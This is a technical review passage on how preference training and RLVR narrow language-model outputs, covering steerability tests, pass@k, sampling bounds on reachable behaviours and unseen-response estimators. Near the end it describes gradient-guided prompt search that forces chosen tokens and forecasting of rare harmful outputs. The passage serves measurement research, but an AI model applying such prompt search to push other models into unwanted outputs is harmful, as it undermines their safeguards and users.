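With RLHF on Llama-3.1, the share of default answers at the trained pole rose from 52% at $\beta=5$ to 92% at $\beta=1000$. Disagreement among annotators made little difference until they were almost evenly split. At $\beta=1000$, the share was 93% when a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other pole, and it fell to 70% when 45% of them did. The reward model trained on a three-to-one majority scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, so the language model received almost the same signal as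 it would have from a unanimous group.

Stronger pressure did not always reduce steerability more. In free-form answers, compliance after RLHF was 4.31 for $\beta=10$ but 5.38 for $\beta=1000$. At $\beta=10$, the model put only 13% of its probability on the letters A and B, down from over 90% before training. Some of the lost steerability may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than from the one-sided reward.

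### What a failed recognition test means

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify the answer the instruction calls for, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. On most questions where the model failed the steering test, it also failed the recognition test, so Dierking and colleagues attribute only a small share of the loss to the second cause.

The scores suggest that "can't" is too strong. A model that had forgotten which answer fits which description would guess and pass about 25% of the recognition tests. Llama passed 11%, so it must often have given the same answer to both descriptions, presumably the one it was trained to give. That habit could hide knowledge the model still has.

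The free-form answers support this. After 1,314 updates, Llama passed 0.7% of the multiple-choice steering tests, but it still leaned towards the opposite pole (4.89) when told to argue for it in its own words. A better recognition test would use a different format from the training questions, such as asking which view a paragraph expresses.

### Restoring the other answer

In the experiment in the table's last row, Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, covering both poles. Recognition and steerability both passed 90% after a few updates. The default stayed at 92% or above in ten of the twelve runs, but fell to 35% in the run that favoured short-term priorities. Free-form steerability also recovered, to 6.63, although about 13% of the answers were unusable.

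A little training can therefore be enough to produce a response that none of the tested prompts produced. Failing to find a prompt that works is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to restore the ability. The multiple-choice steering test used only one wording, so other prompts might also have worked.

But fast recovery does not prove that the ability survived, because the model can also learn new abilities from the same training. The researchers repeated the experiment with survey questions on which two groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, hold opposite majority views. On political questions, the original Llama passed only 13% of recognition tests and 46% of steering tests. After SFT towards one group and then recognition tuning, it passed 64% and 66%, so the tuning did more than restore the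 original model's performance.

The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, so the tuning may have taught the model to attend to a stated principle. A useful control would apply the same tuning to a similar model that never had the ability. If the collapsed model learns much faster than this control, some of the ability probably survived.

These experiments isolate one cause, but they don't show how much steerability commercial models have lost. Each run used multiple-choice questions to push a model towards one side of one value, whereas ordinary post-training combines many goals. Each setting was also run only once.

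Another weakness of the multiple-choice scores is that some trained models gave A and B very little probability, so the test compared two tiny numbers. This does not explain the main result, because in six of the Llama SFT runs A and B kept at least 80% of the probability and steerability was still no higher than 0.9%.

### Choosing the mix of perspectives

Recognition tuning leaves the narrow default in place. For questions where developers want several views to appear by default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching (SDM). The developer chooses a target distribution $q$ over perspectives, and training maximises

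$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)-\frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of perspectives in the model's responses. The first two terms are the ordinary RLHF objective. Let $p_R$ be the mix of perspectives that ordinary RLHF would produce, and let $w$ be $\beta$ divided by $\beta+\eta$. At the optimum, the odds between any two perspectives $s$ and $t$ are

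$$\frac{p^*(s)}{p^*(t)}=\left(\frac{p_R(s)}{p_R(t)}\right)^{1-w}\left(\frac{q(s)}{q(t)}\right)^{w}.$$

Suppose a model trained with RLHF would express one of two views 98% of the time, and the target is an even split. With $w=0.5$, odds of 49 to 1 become 7 to 1, so the rarer view appears in 12.5% of responses instead of 2%. SDM does not change the relative probabilities of responses that express the same view, so it can bring back a missing view but not a missing way of expressing it.

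In practice, a judge model rates sampled responses on the seven-point scale, and the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares them with the target. Pooling makes the method practical, but it also lets a model meet the target by giving one-sided answers to every question, as long as the sides balance overall.

The researchers tested SDM in two runs on a Llama 3 8B model, rewarding one pole of one dimension while penalising divergence from a target on another. The divergence fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for attitudes to hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individualism. The rewarded pole's default probability rose from 43% to 97% and from 82% to 91%. A model can thus move towards both goals at once, but these figures compare each model with its starting point, not with a run without the penalty. The researchers leave the effect on steerability to later work.

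### Counting solutions over many attempts

Research on reasoning has a parallel dispute. RLVR makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but it may do so by teaching new solutions or by making existing ones more likely. The usual test is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Researchers draw $n$ responses to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

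$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. If two of ten responses are correct, pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 0.78. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 measures the model's default behaviour, while pass@k with a large $k$ can detect solutions that the model rarely produces.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR-trained models beat their starting models at small $k$ but fell behind at large $k$ on maths, code and visual problems. The table shows the percentages for Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems as training continued.

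| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later.

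Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because they depend on different problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On 30 problems from the AIME maths competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model missed.

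The researchers checked the reasoning by hand for 25 school maths problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap between them, so lost randomness does not fully explain it. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model beat its base model at every $k$.

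### Can reinforcement learning add solutions?

A model's average score can fall even as it starts solving new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems.

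Some of these gains are probably chance. If training has not changed a problem's success rate, and 256 attempts before training and 256 after produce $c$ successes in total, the probability that all of them come after training is about $2^{-c}$. A single success after training is therefore weak evidence of a gain, but seven with none before would be hard to explain by chance.

They attribute the losses to overtraining. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem therefore can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on fewer solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

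When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This is weaker evidence of new solutions than it seems, because the training may have made rare existing solutions more common. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing eight times out of eight.

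Their method gives the most weight to problems the model rarely solves and ignores those it solves at least half the time. It matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it raised the score from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Much of the narrowing therefore seems avoidable, but there is little evidence of a large expansion.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, tries to settle the dispute with a theorem. Liu assumes that training only changes the probabilities of a fixed list of strategies, and that the same probabilities apply to every problem. If each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, using one more often must reduce success on problems that need another. This loss does not occur when each problem has its own set of probabilities.

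The theorem gives a good explanation of how training on some problems can harm performance on others. But it does not prove Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, because the theorem's fixed list of strategies rules out new ones from the start.

Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can combine existing skills into new strategies. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. The training data excluded every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B+C, along with longer versions, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to produce these solutions. The base model could write such expressions, but it very rarely used them on the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained to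 write simulations of moving objects went from near zero to 60–70% success on new combinations of the skills it had practised, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

Missing skills are harder to supply. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left a third of the component skills out of reinforcement learning, and the training did not recover them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found only weak transfer to tasks that needed an operation the model had not practised.

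A stronger teacher may be able to fill such gaps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@256 rose after a model received teacher guidance on problems near or beyond its limit and then reinforcement learning. The new solutions may have come from the teacher, which would be consistent with Yue and colleagues' result for imitation.

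The crossover does not always occur. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on school maths problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The starting pass@256 supports that for most of the problems, but the 2.4-point gain could come from problems the model newly learned to solve or from ones it could already solve on rare attempts. Their more direct evidence is that simple classifiers trained on the model's hidden states detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at every checkpoint, which suggests that the model's internal representation of such mistakes did not become clearer.

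RLVR in these experiments mostly made existing solutions more likely, and it sometimes made rare ones too rare to find. The composition results are the best evidence that it can do more. Whether a combined solution counts as new depends partly on how rare it must be in the base model's output, since a base model might produce it once in a billion attempts. The experiments used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly short training runs, so they leave open whether much longer training would add more.

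### Combining the tests

The table shows which conclusions different combinations of results would support. "Control" means a similar model that never had the ability and receives the same brief retraining. For reasoning, first-attempt accuracy replaces the default test, many attempts or a hint replace steering, and judging a given solution replaces recognition.

| Default | Steering | Recognition | Brief retraining | Conclusion supported |
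|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Works | Works | Not needed | Only the default is narrow |
| Narrow | Fails | Works | Restores steering | The model can identify the alternative but does not give it on request |
| Narrow | Fails | Fails, well below chance | Restores both | A trained habit may be hiding the ability, so test it in another format |
| Narrow | Fails | Fails, near chance | Restores both much faster than the control learns them | Some of the ability survives, out of reach of the prompts tested |
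| Narrow | Fails | Fails, near chance | Works no faster than in the control | The ability is lost or was never there |
| Varied | Fails | Works | Restores steering | The model gives varied answers but does not choose among them as instructed |

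## Bounding the set of reachable responses from samples

When none of the tested prompts produces a behaviour, what the researcher can rule out depends on how they chose the prompts and how many they tried. If they drew the prompts at random from a stated range, they can use probability theory to put an upper limit on how common the behaviour is within that range.

### Reachable and controllable sets

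In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) gave what they believe is the first formal account of controllability in language models. They grouped sentences by meaning and argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaning given the right prompt, though perhaps only with a small probability. They therefore defined a stronger notion, "almost certain reachability". Later in 2023, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues) defined the reachable set for exact sequences of tokens and searched for short prompts that produce a chosen token.

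Write $x_0$ for the starting context, $\mathcal U$ for the permitted inputs and $y$ for the measured outcome, such as a formality score. The reachable set $\mathcal R(x_0)$ and the controllable set $\mathcal C$ are then

$$\mathcal R(x_0)=\{y:\text{some sequence of inputs from }\mathcal U\text{ leads from }x_0\text{ to }y\},\qquad \mathcal C=\bigcap_{x_0}\mathcal R(x_0).$$

If a model can reach formality levels 2 to 9 from one context, 3 to 10 from another and 1 to 8 from a third, the controllable set for these three contexts is levels 3 to 8.

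Because nobody can try every input, Cheng and colleagues' *GenCtrl* divides the outcomes into $N$ bins and draws inputs at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses. It ignores any bin with a probability below a threshold $p$. It therefore looks for outcomes that random inputs produce with probability at least $p$, rather than every outcome that some input could produce.

### Samples for one starting context

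Their first theorem gives the number of samples needed for one context. If the researcher draws $m$ independent samples, with

$$m\ \ge\ \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the samples include every bin that has a probability of at least $p$.

The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. One draw misses a given bin of this kind with probability at most $1-p$, so all $m$ draws miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the probability of missing at least one of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the second term in the formula.

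The first term, $N$, is included because $m$ draws can hit at most $m$ bins. In practice it is unnecessary, since all $N$ bins can have probability at least $p$ only if $p$ is at most $1/N$, and the second term then exceeds $N$ for any ordinary failure rate.

With 10 bins, $p=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 104 samples. If 104 stories all fall in levels 3 to 9, we can say with 95% confidence that levels 1, 2 and 10 each turn up less than 5% of the time when we draw inputs this way. Lowering $p$ to 0.001 raises the requirement to 5,296 samples.

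Cheng and colleagues checked the theorem on Gemma3-4B. They treated 10,000 scored stories as the true distribution and repeated the estimate 200 times for each sample size. With 104 samples, the estimate contained every sufficiently likely bin in more than 95% of runs, as the theorem guarantees. About 40 samples would have been enough, so the bound was roughly 2.5 times as large as necessary here.

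An example in their appendix, with 8 bins of toxicity scores, $p=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, gives the required sample size as 2,204, but the formula gives 5,073. The smaller number seems to come from using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator. With 2,204 samples, the union bound guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 88%, so anyone planning a test should use the formula.

For a continuous score, the method also counts every score within a margin $\gamma$ of a sample as reached. With the margin of 0.1 used for formality, samples scoring 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the whole scale.

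### Samples from many contexts

To estimate the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues sample $k$ starting contexts, estimate the reachable set for each and keep only the bins that appear in all of them. Their target is the set of bins that the model reaches from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of contexts. The second theorem requires

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

$\epsilon$ limits the error from bins wrongly kept in the estimate, weighted by the share of contexts that reach them. $\delta_C$ is the failure rate from sampling too few contexts. If the failure rate within each context is $\delta_R$, the theorem gives an overall confidence of at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$.

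For outcomes reachable from 90% of contexts, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ both 0.05, the formula gives 57 contexts. A bin that the model reaches from fewer than 90% of contexts has a probability below $0.9^{57}$ of appearing in all 57 sets, which is just under $0.05\times0.05 = 0.0025$.

If the 104-sample test has a 5% chance of failing in each context, the chance that it succeeds in all 57 is only about 5%, so repeating it unchanged in every context is not enough. The table shows how overall confidence rises as the chance of failure in each context falls.

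| Failure rate per context | Samples per context | Samples in all | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 135 | 7,695 | 54% |
| 0.001 | 180 | 10,260 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 225 | 12,825 | 94% |

The extra confidence requires few additional samples because the number of samples grows only logarithmically as the failure rate falls. Cheng and colleagues used software to find the combination that needs the fewest samples for an overall confidence of 95%. With their settings for formality, this is about 12,400 dialogues per model.

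The intersection can leave out a bin that belongs in the target set, although Cheng and colleagues say it never does. A bin that the model reaches from exactly 90% of contexts belongs in the set, but it has only a 0.25% chance of appearing in all 57 samples. Even a bin reachable from 99% of contexts has only a 56% chance. One unusual context can therefore make a model look much less controllable than it is.

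The method can also keep bins that it should exclude. The proof assumes that each estimated set is exact, but the samples can include outcomes with probabilities just below $p$. Suppose a bin has a probability of 6% in half of all contexts and 4% in the rest. With $p=0.05$, only half the contexts count as reaching it, so it should be excluded. But 180 samples almost always include it in either kind of context, and it passes all 57 tests about 98% of the time. The theorem holds if "reached" means that the bin appeared among the samples, which is a looser standard than the stated one.

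*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with *GenCtrl*, keeps a bin if it appears in at least 90% of the sampled contexts, so that one unusual context can't rule it out. This is a more sensible estimate, but the paper gives the same formula for the number of contexts, which relies on requiring every context to agree. Under the new rule, a bin needs to appear in at least 52 of 57 contexts. A bin with a true share of 85% would pass about 13% of the time, and one just below 90% almost half the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating the shares of all ten bins to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 1,200 contexts.

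### Formality in small models

In the formality experiment, another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the conversation openings used as starting contexts. The user then asked for a story with a formality chosen at random between 0 and 1. After each attempt, a templated message gave the model its score, the target score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. In the main runs the models used greedy decoding, so the requested formality was the only source of randomness within a context. A bin therefore had a probability of 5% if 5% of the possible requests led to it.

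Of the three models tested, only Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale, and only with five examples in the first prompt. Feedback alone widened every model's controllable set, but all three leaned towards formal writing. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe Gemma's set after five turns of feedback alone as covering barely half the range. For Qwen and Gemma, the examples plus a single turn covered more of the scale than five turns of feedback without examples, while for SmolLM3-3B the five turns of feedback covered more.

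The examples seem to help partly because the model can copy them. One example, labelled 25% formal, was "Wow I'm so tired." When asked for 25.65%, Qwen wrote that it was tired of the weather, and after one correction its sentence about being fed up with the rain scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it kept telling the reader to proceed to a "designated location" and scored above 99% each time, despite corrections. The experiment shows that Qwen can reach every level with help from nearby examples, but this may not carry over to longer stories or other subjects.

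A model can also cover the whole scale without giving users what they ask for, because a level counts as reached even if the user asked for a different one. Two image generators reached every level of colour saturation, although the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues therefore report the match between request and result separately. When given examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09 on formality.

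Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, larger models did better on both measures. Coverage rose with size throughout this range. The match with the request improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. Even the largest model had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for ignoring the request and picking a formality at random.

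A model's ranking on one property does not predict its ranking on another. When the models were asked for a sentence with a given average word length, again with examples, the controllable set covered 61% of the range for Gemma, 18% for SmolLM3 and 7% for Qwen, which often gave stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". To find out whether a stage of training has reduced steerability, a researcher would have to test each property that matters before and after that stage, using the same contexts and inputs.

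### Why dimension sets the cost

The number of samples needed grows quickly when several attributes are tested together. Ten bins for each of six attributes make a million combinations. If every combination is equally likely, each has a probability of one in a million, so $p=10^{-6}$. The formula then gives about 17 million samples for a single context at $\delta=0.05$. With 57 contexts and a failure rate of 0.001 in each, the total exceeds a billion.

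When attributes are coupled, the outcomes occupy far fewer bins. Suppose two underlying variables determine all six scores, so that the outcomes lie on a curved two-dimensional surface that passes through 300 bins. If these bins are equally likely, about 2,600 samples are enough for one context. Cheng and colleagues state more generally that the number of bins grows with the intrinsic dimension of the outcomes, not with the number of attributes. Low-dimensional structure could therefore make an otherwise impossible test feasible.

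The researcher has to establish that structure before relying on it, because the theorem guarantees finding a bin only if its probability is at least $p$. Someone might assume 300 bins and set $p$ to 1/300 when the outcomes are really spread over a million bins, so thinly that none meets the threshold. The guarantee would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to any of the bins.

Evidence that two attributes are coupled also has to come from the inputs allowed in the test. A model's formal stories may all be long when it is asked only for a story, but it may still write a short formal story when asked for one. The relevant dimension is that of the measured outcomes under the allowed inputs, so the limit that the hidden width places on the rank of next-token logits does not help here.

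Amo Alonso and Pavone say a natural next step is to certify several correlated features jointly. For outcomes that are hard to describe in detail, Cheng and colleagues suggest using very few bins, such as safe and unsafe. This keeps the sample small, but a single unsafe response puts the whole unsafe bin in the reachable set, even if the sample misses other kinds of unsafe response.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

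For open-ended responses, nobody can list the bins in advance. Statisticians faced this problem long ago when estimating how many species a survey had missed. Their methods use the number of types that appear only once or twice in the sample, because the presence of such rare types suggests that there are others the sample missed.

The best-known method is the Good–Turing estimator. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea largely to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code (*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, 2025). If $f_1$ types appear exactly once in $n$ draws, the estimated probability that the next draw will be a new type is $f_1/n$. This probability, which is the total probability of all unseen types, is called the missing mass.

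A symmetry argument explains the formula. In $n+1$ draws, every draw is equally likely to be one whose type appears nowhere else. The expected share of such draws therefore equals the probability that the last draw is new after the first $n$. With $p_y$ for the probability of type $y$, the exact statement, which *Forking* (2026) applies to the continuations of a text, is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1}=\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n .$$

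Suppose that 1,000 responses contain 120 types, of which 40 appear once and 20 appear twice. The estimated missing mass is 40/1,000, or 4%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any distribution. For 1,000 responses, the bound is 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, though the typical error is much smaller.

The number of types seen twice, $f_2$, can be used to estimate how quickly further sampling would reduce the missing mass. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that each extra draw reduces it by $2f_2/n^2$. In the example this is 0.004 percentage points, so another 100 responses would reduce the missing mass from 4% to about 3.6%.

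Chao1 estimates the number of unseen types instead of their total probability. If type $i$ appears $\lambda_i$ times on average in a sample of this size and is fairly rare, it appears exactly $j$ times with a probability close to $e^{-\lambda_i}\lambda_i^j/j!$. Writing $f_0$ for the number of unseen types, we get

$$\mathbb E[f_0]=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad \mathbb E[f_1]=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad 2\,\mathbb E[f_2]=\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

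The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[f_0]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathbb E[f_1]^2}{2\,\mathbb E[f_2]},$$

and Chao1 replaces the expected values on the right with the observed counts. In the example, $40^2/(2\times20)$ is 40, so the estimated total is at least $120+40=160$ types. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which uses the method on collections of music, points out that the estimated share of types seen is therefore an upper limit. Here it is 120/160, or 75%.

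The two sides are equal only if all types are equally common. Otherwise the true number can be far higher, and no sample can rule this out. Suppose the model also has a million other responses, each with a probability of one in a billion. Their combined probability is 0.1%, so 1,000 draws would typically include about one of them. That would raise the estimate from 160 to about 163, although more than a million types exist. Sampling can therefore give a lower bound on the number of response types, but an upper bound requires an assumption about the rare ones.

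### Recent uses on language models

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. A model that gives many different answers is more likely to be wrong, so the count can help flag errors. With the usual ten samples, the ordinary estimate of the entropy over meanings tends to be too low. They correct it by combining Good–Turing estimation with a measure of how far the answers imply one another. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the corrected estimate was closer than the ordinary one to a reference value based on 100 samples and the model's probabilities.

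McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of meanings by dividing the number seen by $1-f_1/n$. This treats the share of probability covered as the share of types covered, but unseen types are usually rarer than seen ones. In the example with 120 types, their formula gives 125, while Chao1 gives at least 160. Their count can still be a useful warning sign, but it is a poor estimate of how many responses are possible.

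The right estimator also depends on what is being estimated. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) compares several on 15 answers to a question about oil producers. The task was to predict how many new types would appear in a limited number of further draws. Chao1 and a similar method gave numbers that were much too large for this task because they estimate all unseen types. *SENECA* (2026) uses missing mass to estimate entropy from small samples, and tests the estimates on species counts and on detecting incorrect answers.

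Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, take the approach furthest. They asked models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, removed any they could not verify and merged different names for the same theorem. They then predicted how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many responses. The predictions reversed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 compared with 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 compared with 1,189).

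These totals are too unstable to support such a reversal. The prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers of items seen once, twice, three times and so on. When extrapolating this far with the simplest version of the formula, each item seen once adds about 6, each item seen twice subtracts about 14, and each item seen three times adds about 19, so small changes in the counts can change the total a lot. Some of the estimates are impossible. DeepSeek-V3 is estimated to have 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts, including theorems. Mistral-7B is estimated to have 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases altogether.

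Li and colleagues also conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but in their own results for theorems and diseases, the share is above 50% in 21 of 36 cases. They show convincingly that long lists of responses leave out things the model could name, although the size of the gap is not well established.

### What a deliberate search could find

All these estimates describe what happens when inputs come from a particular distribution. The sampling method's guarantee covers only the distribution that the researcher chose, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Amo Alonso and Pavone's claim that a certificate of this kind holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution" is therefore wrong for that method.

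Some researchers extend sampling to events too rare to observe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives every query a continuous risk score, even if its response was harmless, and uses the scores from a small test to predict the worst cases among many more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly estimates each query's chance of producing a harmful response. If one query in 1,000 exceeds some level of risk, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will. The paper used 30% of its 7,725 queries to predict the rest and found the forecasts reliable. But the queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so a random split would put versions of the same query in both parts. These forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test.

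A response that is improbable under ordinary inputs may still be reachable, because someone trying to produce it will not choose inputs at random. Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation of a Wikipedia passage. Across three models, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens to which the model had given the highest probability. Prompts of at most four tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

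With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible four-token prompts. If only one of them produced a given response, random sampling would need about $3\times10^{20}$ attempts to find it with 95% probability. A search that uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to change can succeed with far fewer attempts.

Searching over prompts can prove that an outcome is reachable, but not that it is unreachable, because a better search might succeed. Ruling an outcome out for every possible prompt requires a mathematical argument about the model. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit of this kind, but only for a single self-attention head, which is a small part of one layer.
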